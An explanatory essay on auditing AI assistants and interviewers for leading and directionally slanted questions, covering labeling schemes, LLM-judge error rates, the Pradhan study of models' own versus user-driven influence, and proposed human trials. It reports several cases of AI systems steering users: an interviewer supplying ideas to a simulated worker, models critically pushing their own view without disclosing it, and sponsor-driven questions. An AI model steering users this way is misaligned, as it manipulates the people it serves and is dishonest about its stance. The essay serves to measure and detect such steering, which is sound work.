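SparkMe's design may encourage leading questions. Every few turns, it simulates how the conversation might continue and looks for lines of questioning that should cover the planned topics and bring up new themes without taking too long. These criteria don't penalize leading questions, although Anugraha and colleagues say researchers could add other goals or constraints.

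In one test, the AI interviewer SparkMe suggested to a simulated legal worker that AI could be seen as a "stress test" for the worker's own reasoning, and asked, "how do you intentionally design your interactions to maximize those moments of insight". The reply began, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning". The paper presents this exchange as a successful exploration of a new theme, but the interviewer had supplied both the phrase and the idea that the worker did this on purpose. The simulated worker had instructions to answer every question, whereas a real person might have objected. If real people accepted such suggestions, a researcher could mistake the interviewer's ideas for the interviewees' own.

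### Ordinary conversations

None of these rates applies directly to a general assistant. An AI interviewer's job is to ask questions, and researchers usually tell it to be neutral. An assistant mostly answers questions, though it may ask one to clarify a request or offer to do more.

Such offers can steer users too. Suppose the user who is thinking of changing jobs asks how to reply to the software firm, and the assistant explains and then adds, "Would you like me to draft a polite message turning down the offer?" The question makes declining easier to carry out than accepting, and might also suggest that the assistant expects her to decline. Offering to draft either an acceptance or a refusal would be more balanced, but would still leave out asking for more time.

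To count such cases, researchers would need to separate clarifying questions from closing offers and record which options each offer included. Counting question marks would not distinguish a clarifying question such as "Is the offer in writing?" from the offer to draft a refusal, and it would miss steering by statements such as "I can draft the refusal if that helps."

Telling a model to avoid a type of question may not be enough, since GPT-4, ChatGPT and InterviewBot all broke simple rules about how to ask questions in interviews. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such rules better. But a developer who writes "never ask leading questions" in an assistant's instructions would still need to check its conversations for them.

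### Questions for the user to click

Search engines and AI assistants also suggest questions for users to ask. Under an answer about changing jobs, an assistant might display the clickable question "What are the risks of leaving a stable job?" The suggestion sets the next subject, as the assistant's own questions do in the job dialogue, but the user may feel that she chose the subject herself.

Companies can sell these places to advertisers. In 2024, the AI search company Perplexity announced that it would test sponsored follow-up questions, which it would label as sponsored. It said its own technology, not the advertiser, would write the answers. Amazon's sponsored prompts are a similar feature for shopping. An advertiser can gain even without controlling the answer, because the user may ask about its product instead of a competitor's. A "Sponsored" label shows that someone paid for the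 question, but not which questions the user would otherwise have seen. In Salvi and colleagues' trial with sponsored books, such labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

Researchers have audited the older version of this feature, the suggestions that appear as people type into a search engine. Fabian Haak and Philipp Schaer's 2021 study, *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, analyzed 34 months of suggestions from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for the names of German politicians. It sorted the suggestions into personal topics, places, and politics and economics, and compared politicians by sex, age, party and region.

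People pay more attention to suggestions near the top of a list, so Haak and Schaer gave these more weight. For each position *i* from 1 to 10, they calculated (2^*P* − 1)/log₂(*i* + 1), where *P* is the share of suggestions in that position that were about a given topic, and added up the results. If the first suggestion was always political, it added (2 − 1)/log₂2 = 1 to the politics score, and if the third was always political, it added (2 − 1)/log₂4 = 0.5. On this measure, male politicians averaged 0.70 for politics and female politicians 0.49. Political suggestions also appeared about one place lower for women.

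A year later, the same researchers found that female politicians had a larger share of political suggestions than male politicians, the reverse of their earlier result. In *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) collected Google's suggestions for the names of 55 leading German politicians, then its suggestions for those suggestions, and so on for up to eight levels. They also added each letter of the alphabet to the names to bring up suggestions that a user would see while typing. This produced 21,407 suggestions in two days. The difference between women and men was only just significant (*p* = 0.045), and the politician's sex explained just 7.4% of the variation.

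The studies differed in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the result. The earlier one looked only at the first list of suggestions for each name, but covered far more people and two more search engines. The later one included longer phrases and followed the suggestions much further. Haak and Schaer think the first list may have a different slant from later lists. If the same is true of AI assistants, an auditor who checks only the first set of suggested questions could misjudge where they lead.

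Both studies also depend on an assumption about what neutral suggestions would look like. Haak and Schaer assume that a politician's sex should not affect the suggested topics. But search engines base suggestions partly on what other people have searched, so a difference might come from the public's interests rather than the company's choices.

Audits like these record what a search engine displays, and can't measure whether anyone changes their mind. Haak and Schaer cite Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson's 2015 work as evidence that suggestions could change the outcome of national elections, while noting that others have questioned the strength of the effect. However, the 2015 experiments changed the order of the search results, not the suggestions, so their estimate can't be applied to suggested questions. Click records wouldn't show whether a suggestion influenced someone either, because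 a user who clicks on a question about the risks of leaving her job may have been about to type it herself. Only a randomized experiment could show whether the suggestion made a difference.

Audits can't establish intent either. In 2012, Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued Google because searches for her name brought up suggestions such as "escort" and "prostitution". News coverage of the dispute led more people to search for those words and click on the suggestions, which reinforced them without anyone at Google having to intend it. Outsiders can also manipulate suggestions on purpose, and no one can tell from the suggestions alone whether this has happened.

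## Testing single questions for leading wording

To find out how often a chatbot asks leading questions, an auditor has to label every question in its conversations. Forensic psychologists already do this with interviews of children, and the auditor could use much of their method.

### Labeling a transcript

A coder splits the transcript into utterances, reads each question together with what came before it, and chooses one label from a written list. A second coder independently labels part of the same material, and the researchers calculate how often the two agree.

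*Online Simulation Training of Child Sexual Abuse Interviews With Feedback* (Haginoya, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2020) used 13 labels for the questions that Japanese students asked child avatars. The table shows the most relevant labels, with the researchers' examples and invented equivalents for the user who is thinking of changing jobs.

| Label | What the question does | Asked of a child | Asked of the user |
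|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Asks for a free account | "Tell me about your family" | "Tell me about the offer." |
| Directive | Asks for more about something already mentioned | "What game did you play?" | "What does the software firm make?" |
| Option-posing | Raises something new without implying an answer | "Do you play with dad?" | "Do you have any savings?" |
| Suggestive | Implies which answer the asker expects | "Did your dad do something bad to you?" | "The pay cut must worry you, right?" |

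As in court, the right label can depend on what was said earlier. "How will you cope with the longer commute?" is directive if the user has already said that her commute will be longer, and suggestive if she hasn't.

Some of the 13 labels make sense only for children, so an auditor should drop them. Haginoya and colleagues advise against asking young children when something happened or what they think of their grandfather, because these questions are too hard for them. But a career adviser could hardly avoid asking an adult how she feels about her job.

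Researchers also disagree about which questions count as leading. *Using an AI-based avatar for interviewer training at Children's Advocacy Centers* reserves the label for tag questions, such as those ending in "wasn't it?", and for statements that work as questions, such as "I wonder what made his hands all wet?" By that rule, "Did your dad do something bad to you?" is a yes/no question and counts as option-posing. "What will you do when your savings run out?" would not count as leading either, even though it presupposes that the savings will run out. Two auditors using different definitions could therefore report very different rates of leading questions for the same transcripts.

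### How well people and software agree

In the 2020 study, a student who didn't know which participants had received training labeled 1,475 of the questions again. The student's labels matched the original ones 74% of the time. Some of those matches would have happened by chance, because a few labels are very common. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

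The researchers report a kappa of 0.634. With observed agreement of 74%, this implies a chance agreement of about 29%, since (0.74 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.29) = 0.63. The coders in the Children's Advocacy Centers study reached 0.85 on 6,653 questions, but they had only four labels, and tag questions are easy to recognize by their form. A scheme that covers presuppositions will catch more of the questions that matter here, but coders using it will probably agree less often.

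Software that simulates a child has to classify questions too, because the type of question determines how the avatar answers. Haginoya, Ibe and colleagues (2023), in *AI avatar tells you what happened*, trained a classifier on 8,754 Japanese questions that people had labeled. It counted short sequences of characters and learned which ones went with which label. The researchers added a list of suggestive keywords so that the software would not classify "Tell me about someone hurting you" as an invitation when the child had not mentioned being hurt.

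The classifier chose the right label for 71% of the questions held out of its training data. But when 42 professionals used the system, its labels matched human ones only 52% of the time across 11 types of question (κ = 0.42). The drop occurred even though the two people who checked its labels had also helped to label its training data. New speakers and speech recognition errors may both have contributed. The classifier did better at separating recommended questions from the rest, with 72% agreement (κ = 0.49). An auditor should therefore test a classifier on questions from the chatbot under audit rather than rely on its score on other data.

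A later system did better on an easier task. In *Enhancing questioning skills through child avatar chatbot training with feedback*, Røed, Baugerud and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to sort questions into open, closed, and "who, what, where" questions. Its kappa with human coders was 0.80 on 3,206 turns. However, the closed category combined leading questions with plain yes/no questions, so a classifier could get this score without distinguishing "Was it a man?" from "There was a red carpet there, wasn't there?"

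### InterviewPlayground

The most thorough test of automatic labeling for leading questions is in *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces a set of simulated interviewees for testing AI interviewers and a report card for scoring the transcripts, which includes the number of leading questions.

An LLM judge, a language model that labels another system's output against a written rubric, counts the leading questions. Ivey and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave it ten interview turns at a time, with the interviewer's utterances numbered, and it marked each utterance as leading or not. Their rubric defines a leading question as one worded to suggest a desired or expected answer, to "embed an assumption", or to otherwise steer the participant towards a particular response. Unlike the rule about tag questions, this definition covers presuppositions.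 But the last criterion is vague, and a strict judge could apply it to almost any follow-up.

To check the judge, three people with experience in qualitative research rated 100 excerpts, half from interviews with real people and half from simulations. They made 1,800 judgments, which works out at 300 for each of six measures. For five of the measures, Ivey and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa:

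| Measure | Agreement among the three people | Agreement between the judge and the median person |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptiveness | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Leading questions | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Support and rapport | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Unclear questions | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The judge therefore identified leading questions about as consistently as the experts did. The median of three ratings removes any one person's odd choices, so it is easier to match than another individual's ratings. For that reason, the difference between 0.70 and 0.68 is not evidence that the judge was slightly better than a person. Alpha also doesn't measure whether the judge mostly missed leading questions or mostly flagged harmless ones.

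Ivey and colleagues then tested whether simulated interviews can stand in for real ones. Five AI interviewers, including SparkMe and MimiTalk, interviewed 450 people about weight management, Asian American identity and politics, or the use of AI at work. The same five interviewed 30 simulated participants on each topic. Each simulated participant had 200 invented memories and a low, medium or high level of traits such as knowledge and willingness to disclose. For each reply, a language model received the five memories that best fit the question.

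This produced 15 pairs of results, one for each interviewer on each topic. Across 12 measures, the average correlation between real and simulated interviews was 0.86. For leading questions it was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 0.99). When a model with only 0.8 billion parameters played the participants, the average across all measures fell to 0.62, but the correlation for leading questions was still 0.93. How many leading questions an AI interviewer asks seems to depend mainly on the interviewer and much less on who is answering.

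This helps anyone who wants to compare systems cheaply before releasing them, but it has two limits. The same judge labeled both sets of transcripts, so if it tended to flag harmless questions from one interviewer, it would do so in both sets and raise the correlation. Simulated participants also can't show how people respond to leading questions, because the researchers instructed those with poor memories to accept many details that a question presupposed, and knowledgeable ones to correct false premises.

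Ivey and colleagues don't treat every leading question as a fault, since some styles of interviewing use them deliberately. Their count records what an interviewer did, and the researcher decides whether it was appropriate.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms if leading questions are rare. Suppose a chatbot asks 1,000 questions and 5% of them are leading. The judge catches 80% of the leading questions and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

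| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not leading | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or 30%. Accuracy is misleading here, because the judge is correct on about 895 of the 1,000 questions, while a judge that never flagged anything would be correct on about 950. Kappa is a better measure, since it is only 0.39 for this judge and zero for one that never flags.

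The judge in InterviewPlayground is probably better than this. If it caught 80% of leading questions and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the rest, its kappa at the same 5% rate would be about 0.70. Of every 62 questions it flagged, 40 would be leading and 22 would not, so a person should read any flagged question before citing it as an example of a chatbot's misconduct.

The errors also distort the overall rate. In the original example, an auditor who simply reported the share of flagged questions would announce 13.5% instead of 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct such a figure if the judge's error rates are known:

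true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that gives (13.5% − 10%)/(80% − 10%) = 5%.

The correction can fail when an auditor compares several systems and assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. Suppose the judge often mistakes chatbot C's chatty style for leading wording and so wrongly flags 14% of C's harmless questions. The last column shows what an auditor would report after assuming a false-flag rate of 10% for every system.

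| Chatbot | Really leading | Harmless questions flagged | All questions flagged | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 13.5% | 5.0% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| C | 5% | 14% | 17.3% | 10.4% |

Chatbot C now looks worse than B, although B asks twice as many leading questions. The uncorrected figures also put them in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for different systems can reverse a comparison in this way. The risk is greater with a worse judge, because the formula divides by the gap between the judge's catch rate and its false-flag rate, and a smaller gap magnifies any error.

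An auditor who publishes a rate for each chatbot should therefore estimate the judge's errors separately for each one, by having people label a random sample of that chatbot's questions. The sample has to include questions the judge did not flag, because any leading questions it missed will be among them. The sample also has to be large, because if 5% of questions are leading, a sample of 200 will contain only about ten leading questions. If the judge caught eight of those ten, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and the published figure should include a margin of error that reflects this.

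### Adding a direction label

Even a perfect judge of wording would pass the original job dialogue, because its five questions steer the user only through their choice of subject. The possible exception is the question about long hours, which assumes that the user has a family.

One remedy is to give each question a second label for direction. A question gets +1 if it brings to mind reasons to take the new job, −1 if it brings to mind reasons to stay, and 0 if it does neither or does both equally. The mean of these labels measures the slant of the set.

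| Question | Leading? | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| How long could you live on your savings if the new job did not work out? | No | −1 |
| What do you know about the firm's finances? | No | −1 |
| Which benefits, if any, would you give up by leaving? | No | −1 |
| If the hours turned out longer than promised, how would that affect your family? | No | −1 |
| How easily could you get your old job back? | No | −1 |

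The mean is −1, the lowest possible score. Another coder might give the question about finances a 0, because the firm could be thriving, which would make the mean −0.8. Either way, the label detects what the wording test missed.

Researchers already label therapists' questions in this way. In motivational interviewing, a style of counseling, the therapist tries to get clients to voice their own reasons for changing a habit. In *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues (2026) studied 35 sessions with four clients who were trying to cut down on alcohol or cannabis. Coders sorted the therapists' questions into those about changing, those about not changing, two-sided questions and neutral ones. Agreement between coders was high (kappa = 0.88), but this figure covers all the study's main codes, not just the direction of questions.

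The labels also matched what clients said next. Clients gave reasons or plans for change after 52% of the questions about changing, compared with 15% of the questions about not changing and 5% of the neutral ones. This suggests that coders can tell which considerations a question will call up. It doesn't show that anyone's mind changed, because the differences are partly due to people's tendency to answer the question they are asked.

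This is harder for software. In *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*, Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues (2024) trained a Dutch language model on chats from a suicide prevention helpline. They measured its performance with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most examples of a category and is usually right when it assigns that category. The model scored 0.64 for open questions that encouraged change, 0.69 for those that discouraged it and 0.72 for neutral ones. One of its most common errors was labeling a neutral open question as encouraging change.

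An error like that matters more for a mean than for a count of mistakes. If a chatbot asks ten neutral questions and the software marks two of them +1, the mean is +0.2 and the chatbot appears slanted when it isn't. Collecting more conversations wouldn't fix this, because errors tend to cancel out only when they go in both directions. The model was small by current standards, and a newer one might do much better, but an auditor would need to check that it makes about as many errors in each direction.

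### Who decides what balance is?

Motivational interviewing has an agreed goal, such as quitting cannabis, so coders know which direction is toward the goal and which is away from it. The user who asks for help with a job offer has no such goal, so someone has to decide what the two sides are. She might also have a third option, such as asking the insurer for a raise, which doesn't fit on a scale from −1 to +1.

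Someone also has to decide what mean would be fair, which won't be zero if, for example, the software firm is close to bankruptcy. The mean also gives every question equal weight, so a question about the quality of the office coffee would cancel out one about losing medical cover for a sick child. A reasonable approach would be to give the user's first message to career advisers with different views, ask each to write five questions, and compare the chatbot's mean with theirs. People could then disagree about which advisers to choose, but they could see what standard was being used.

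Auditors of political bias face the same difficulty. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares the neutrality of the two encyclopedias using a judge whose instructions include a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's own policy. Since this might have favored Wikipedia, the researchers reran part of the test without the definition. Anyone who publishes a direction score could similarly report how much it changes under another reasonable definition of balance.

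If a language model assigns the labels, its own leanings can affect the score. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested this by giving three judge models a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and a balanced one. The average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5, where positive means left-leaning. The researchers chose one judge from the left of the range they observed, one from the right and one from near the center, yet all three gave the balanced answer a similar score. Averaging several judges would not remove an error they share. However, the test used only one balanced answer, and that answer may have leaned slightly left, in which case the judges were right.

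An auditor could first run the judge on sets of questions that people on both sides of a decision accept as balanced. If the judge gave those sets an average score of −0.2, a chatbot that scored −0.2 would have no apparent slant. The auditor should repeat this for each subject, because a judge may be reliable on one and not on another. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judges' scores for political answers had a correlation of 0.92 overall, but only 0.40 on gun control.

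Agreement between models also doesn't show that they agree with people. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares the average ratings that three judge models and three people gave 100 answers on a scale from far left to far right. The correlation was 0.63. The researchers deliberately picked the kind of answer on which the models disagreed most, so this may be close to a worst case.

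A model should not grade its own questions either. *Clash of Languages* (2026) examined three models that both wrote and judged political texts. It found that Cohere's model rated its own texts 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did. Google's Gemini showed almost no such bias, but an auditor can't know in advance which models have it.

Even with perfect labels, five questions are very few. An assistant that chose the side of each question by tossing a coin would point all five the same way in one conversation out of 16.

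## Testing whole conversations for direction

A test for directional questioning has to compare many conversations and, if possible, find out what the users believe afterward. Researchers already run large tests of how AI systems influence people, but in most of them they look for arguments, which an assistant that only asks questions doesn't make.

### What existing tests measure

Persuasion trials measure how far a model can move people when told to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people an average of 8.3 points, relative to a control group that had no such conversation. Telling the models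 to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In their second experiment, the chatbot always argued against the view a person already held. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 757 words and the person wrote 68.

These trials show what a model can do when told to persuade, which may differ from what it does when a user asks for help with a decision. The researchers also looked for the source of persuasion mainly in the model's statements. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation and found that instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion. The assistant in the job dialogue made no claims, so its count would be zero.

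That finding is some reason to expect questions to persuade less than arguments. Models told to use deep canvassing, the style of conversation that Broockman and Kalla studied in Miami, also did worse than models told simply to be persuasive. But the deep canvassing models could also make arguments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of questions.

Developers also test whether their models treat political views evenly. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these tests. Anthropic asks a model to make the case for each side of an issue, and OpenAI asks a model slanted versions of the same question.

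The job assistant could do well on both kinds of test. If a tester asked for one essay in favor of leaving and another in favor of staying, it might write two equally good ones. In a persuasion trial, its score would depend on how well it argues when told to. Neither result would show that it asks only about risks when a user wants help deciding.

### Advice compared with advocacy

Pradhan and colleagues wanted to know whether models that argue both sides equally well also give even-handed advice. They used 220 contested questions, each with two opposing answers. Public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software engineering had 50 questions each, and the other 20 were about how far to trust AI. The researchers put every question to six models in four ways, always in a fresh conversation:

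- **Forced choice:** The model had to pick one of the two answers. The researchers repeated this six times and treated the result as the model's own side.
- **Advocacy:** The model had to write the strongest argument for one answer.
- **Hypothetical:** A user reported having been asked the question, mentioned leaning towards one answer, and wanted help thinking it through.
- **Advice:** The user faced the decision personally and again mentioned a leaning.

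Two other language models then scored the replies. The researchers aligned the scores with each model's own side, so +4 meant the strongest support for that side and −4 the strongest support for the other.

Each question therefore gives a pair of scores. One is for a user who leans the model's way (*s*₁) and the other is for a user who leans the opposite way (*s*₂). Pradhan and colleagues calculate two quantities from them:

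own influence = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2

ask influence = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/2

Suppose a model's own opinion is that people should stay in secure jobs. Its reply scores +3 when the user wants to stay and −1 when the user wants to leave. Its own influence is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and its ask influence is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the advice mostly follows the user, with a smaller pull towards staying. A model that always backed the user completely would score +4 and −4, giving an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. A model that gave everyone its own opinion at full strength would score +4 both times, which reverses those two values.

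When the task was advocacy, all six models did almost exactly as the user asked. Ask influence averaged 3.87 and own influence was close to zero. They behaved very differently when a user wanted help thinking. These are the results for the hypothetical version of the policy questions:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies that reached no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
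| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Grok pushed its own view hardest. All six of its replies about canceling student debt began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported whatever the user already thought. Sonnet and Muse look alike in the table because both usually declined to reach a conclusion. In the forced choice, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%, which suggests that Muse's replies usually left out a strong opinion and Sonnet's rarely did.

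When the decision was the user's own, ask influence fell by about another half point on average, and own influence hardly changed. Every model also pushed its own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy questions.

The models rarely disclosed their own view when they criticized the user's. In the hypothetical version, 31% of replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position. Of those, 85% did not disclose that the model held a view, so roughly a quarter of all hypothetical replies criticized the user's position without this disclosure. Sonnet disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies, Grok in 1% and Muse in none. Replies were also critical more often when the user leaned against the model's view (46%) than when the user agreed with it (16%).

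Some of this influence may be good advice. The questions are supposed to have no correct answer, but one asks whether an executive should use a competitor's confidential information, and another whether to stand in the aisle while the plane is still taxiing. A model that tells everyone to stay seated is right, but it still gets a high score for own influence. This problem probably affects the moral and social questions more than the policy ones. Pradhan and colleagues also used one English prompt for each version, looked only at single replies, and did not check their judges against human ratings.

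One of their examples shows how questions can favour one side. A user leaned towards making pair programming (two people writing code together) a small team's regular practice. Sonnet's own side was against this. It asked "What problem are you actually solving?" and whether the user had distinguished "sometimes valuable" from "always default". The judges scored the reply 2.5 points towards Sonnet's side.

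But Sonnet also stated that the research on pairing was more mixed than its advocates usually admit. If the reply had contained only questions, the judges might well have given it a 0, because they were told to score the support a reply expresses. An earlier check might have discarded it for having too little content to score. So the method would probably miss the slant of the job dialogue.

### Reversing the assistant's interest

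A tester could adapt the idea of paired conversations to an assistant that only asks questions. The test proposed here would vary the assistant's interest as well as the user's leaning, and would measure where the user ends up instead of what the assistant says. It has five steps:

1. Write one opening message from the user and one fixed set of facts about her and the two jobs.
2. Prepare two versions of the assistant that differ only in their interest. The instructions for one mention that the insurer pays for the service, and the instructions for the other mention that the software firm does.
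3. Let the assistant ask questions but say nothing else, apart from a fixed "Thank you" after each answer.
4. Run many conversations with each version.
5. Ask every user how likely she is to take the new job, from 0 to 100, and compare the averages.

The third step removes praise and recommendations, so any difference must come from the questions. The fourth step is needed because an assistant with a goal may still vary its questions at random, as in Banchio and colleagues' model.

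Suppose half the users lean towards leaving at the start and half towards staying. The final ratings might look like this:

| User's leaning at the start | Software firm pays | Insurer pays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards leaving | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Towards staying | 40 | 32 | 8 |

The users' own leanings account for 30 points in these invented results. The other 8 points depend on who pays for the assistant, which has no bearing on whether the user would be better off at the software firm.

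The wording of the instructions affects what the test measures. Ordering the assistant to favor its sponsor tests how much it can steer users with questions, while only mentioning the sponsor tests whether it steers them without being told to. A developer would want to know both, but a bad result on the second test would be more worrying for ordinary use.

A model's own opinion is harder to reverse because it isn't written in the model's instructions, but Pradhan and colleagues' work on the three models with public weights suggests a way. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model agreed with the user. On policy questions, the probe identified Ministral's side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies followed the user almost completely. The researchers then pushed the internal activity against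 the model's own side while it wrote. Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76, so its replies favored the side it had opposed. A random push of the same strength did not reverse the replies this way.

A tester could therefore run the same model twice, once with its own side and once with that side reversed, allowing it only to ask questions each time. The technique is still crude. At full strength it garbled about half of Ministral's replies, and Muse barely changed in the version where the researchers pushed the model only when it disagreed with the user.

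The reversal test also misses any slant that stays the same whoever pays. If both versions ask mostly about risks, both groups of users become more cautious and the difference between them is zero. To detect such a slant, the tester needs a third group that gets balanced questions.

### Starting with simulated users

Hundreds of conversations with real people are expensive, so a tester might begin with a simulated user, a language model playing the woman with the job offer. Ivey and colleagues' results suggest that simulated conversations are a good guide to what an AI interviewer asks. The tester could label the direction of each question and compare the averages for the two versions.

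This would not need many conversations. Suppose the assistant asks five questions in each conversation, each labeled +1 or −1 for its direction, with roughly half pointing each way. If the questions' directions are independent of each other, about 79 conversations with each version give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between the two versions' average labels. If all five questions in a conversation always point the same way, each version needs about 393 conversations, which still takes little computing.

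Simulated users are much less reliable for measuring where people end up. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to persuade real people, who rated their agreement with a claim after each of its messages, and compared the results with those of several simulated users. A language model judge rated how human each conversation and its changes in belief looked, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80.0, and an ordinary language model playing the user scored 64.7. A simulator that tracked a set of connected beliefs and updated their probabilities after each message scored 81.3.

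The choice of simulator also changed which AI persuaders ranked highest. A tester who used only one simulator could conclude that assistant A steers more than assistant B, when another simulator would have ranked B higher. Even the better simulator might not suit this test, because it breaks each message into arguments. It might hardly react to "How easily could you get your old job back?", which contains no arguments.

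Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, plan to use simulations to screen each new model for unusual influence, and to run a human experiment only when a simulation flags something, which would save money. For an assistant that only asks questions, however, the trigger should be a slant in its questions, because a simulated user whose views don't change is weak evidence that a real user's views wouldn't change.

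### A trial with people

The human version would recruit people who face a real decision with modest stakes, such as whether to take an evening course, and assign them at random to three groups. Two groups would each talk to a different version of the question-only assistant. The third would use the same chat window to answer the same number of neutral questions, which advisers with different views had written in advance. Everyone would rate their inclination before and after.

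Moore and colleagues have shown that people will bring their own decisions to such an experiment. In one part of their study, 106 participants each described a decision they faced, such as whether to leave their job for a less stressful role, and GPT-5 argued against the option they were leaning toward. They moved significantly further in GPT-5's direction than a control group that discussed something else. But GPT-5 wasn't limited to asking questions, and the published totals imply a control group of only nine people, so this result can't be used to estimate the effect of questions.

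In that experiment and in Chen and colleagues' second one, the side the AI took depended on what the person already thought. For the reversal test, researchers should assign each person a version at random. The results would then show whether questions work better when they agree with a person's leaning or oppose it.

Ratings after every turn could reveal more than a single rating at the end. Of the 84 people Moore and colleagues studied, 44 barely changed their beliefs, while the other 40 shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. An average of the final ratings would have hidden both patterns. With the job assistant, turn-by-turn ratings might show that most of the movement followed the question about her family.

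The drawback is that each rating is also a question. Someone who has just answered "60" may feel she ought to stay near 60, or may start to wonder what the researchers are looking for. To check for this, the tester could have a random half of each group give ratings only at the beginning and the end.

Asking participants whether the assistant steered them would not adequately replace these measurements. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that their 34 participants often missed subtle manipulation or took it for ordinary help.

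Researchers should follow up some weeks later and ask people what they decided as well as how they feel. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trial, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. But GPT-4o had given people arguments they could remember, so the effect of a question may fade at a different rate.

The delay also creates an ethical problem. Explaining the slant straight after the conversation would spoil the follow-up, but if the researchers wait a month, a participant may act on a one-sided set of questions in the meantime. This is a good reason to study low-stakes decisions, such as whether to take an evening course, before higher-stakes ones, such as whether to accept a job offer.

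### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 4 points on the 100-point scale, about half of what Hackenburg and colleagues' models achieved when told simply to be persuasive. Assume that people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 4² ≈ 613 people.

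The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Most of the variation in final ratings exists before anyone talks to the assistant, because some people arrive keen to leave and others don't. Researchers can remove much of it by adjusting for the first rating. If the first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the remaining share of the variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and each group needs about 613 × 0.36 ≈ 221 people. With a correlation of 0.6, each group needs about 392. The standard deviation and correlations are illustrative assumptions, so a real trial should estimate them in a pilot.

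Reversal makes the test more sensitive. If one version moves people 4 points above the neutral group and the other moves them 4 points below it, the two groups end up 8 points apart. Doubling the difference cuts the required sample to a quarter, or about 55 people per group with the 0.8 correlation. The researchers would still need 221 per group to compare either version with the neutral questionnaire.

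Detecting an effect at the follow-up takes more people. If 40% of a 4-point effect survives for a month, only 1.6 points are left to detect, and each group needs about 1,380 people. That figure assumes that nobody drops out and that the first rating still predicts the last one equally well after a month, and neither is likely. If a trial with 221 people per group found nothing at the follow-up, that would be poor evidence that the effect had disappeared.

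### Choosing a baseline

The size of the influence depends on what the researchers compare it with. Suppose people would stay at an average of 50 if nobody talked to them. A balanced questionnaire would move them to 54, the assistant moves them to 56, and a long discussion with well-informed people who disagree would move them to 58. The assistant therefore moves people 6 points compared with no conversation, 2 points too far compared with the questionnaire, and 2 points too little compared with the discussion.

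Comparing people with a group that chats about something unrelated can't isolate the effect of the questions' slant, because that group, like one that has no conversation, doesn't have to think the decision over. But it does rule out the explanation that ratings changed because talking to any chatbot improves people's mood.

DeliberationBench, a benchmark by Kroner Dale and colleagues, uses a more demanding baseline, drawn from four deliberative polls with 2,460 participants in total. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses policies in small groups and questions experts, and organizers record everyone's views before and after. The researchers then had more than 4,000 Americans either discuss the same topics with one of six AI models or talk to an AI about travel.

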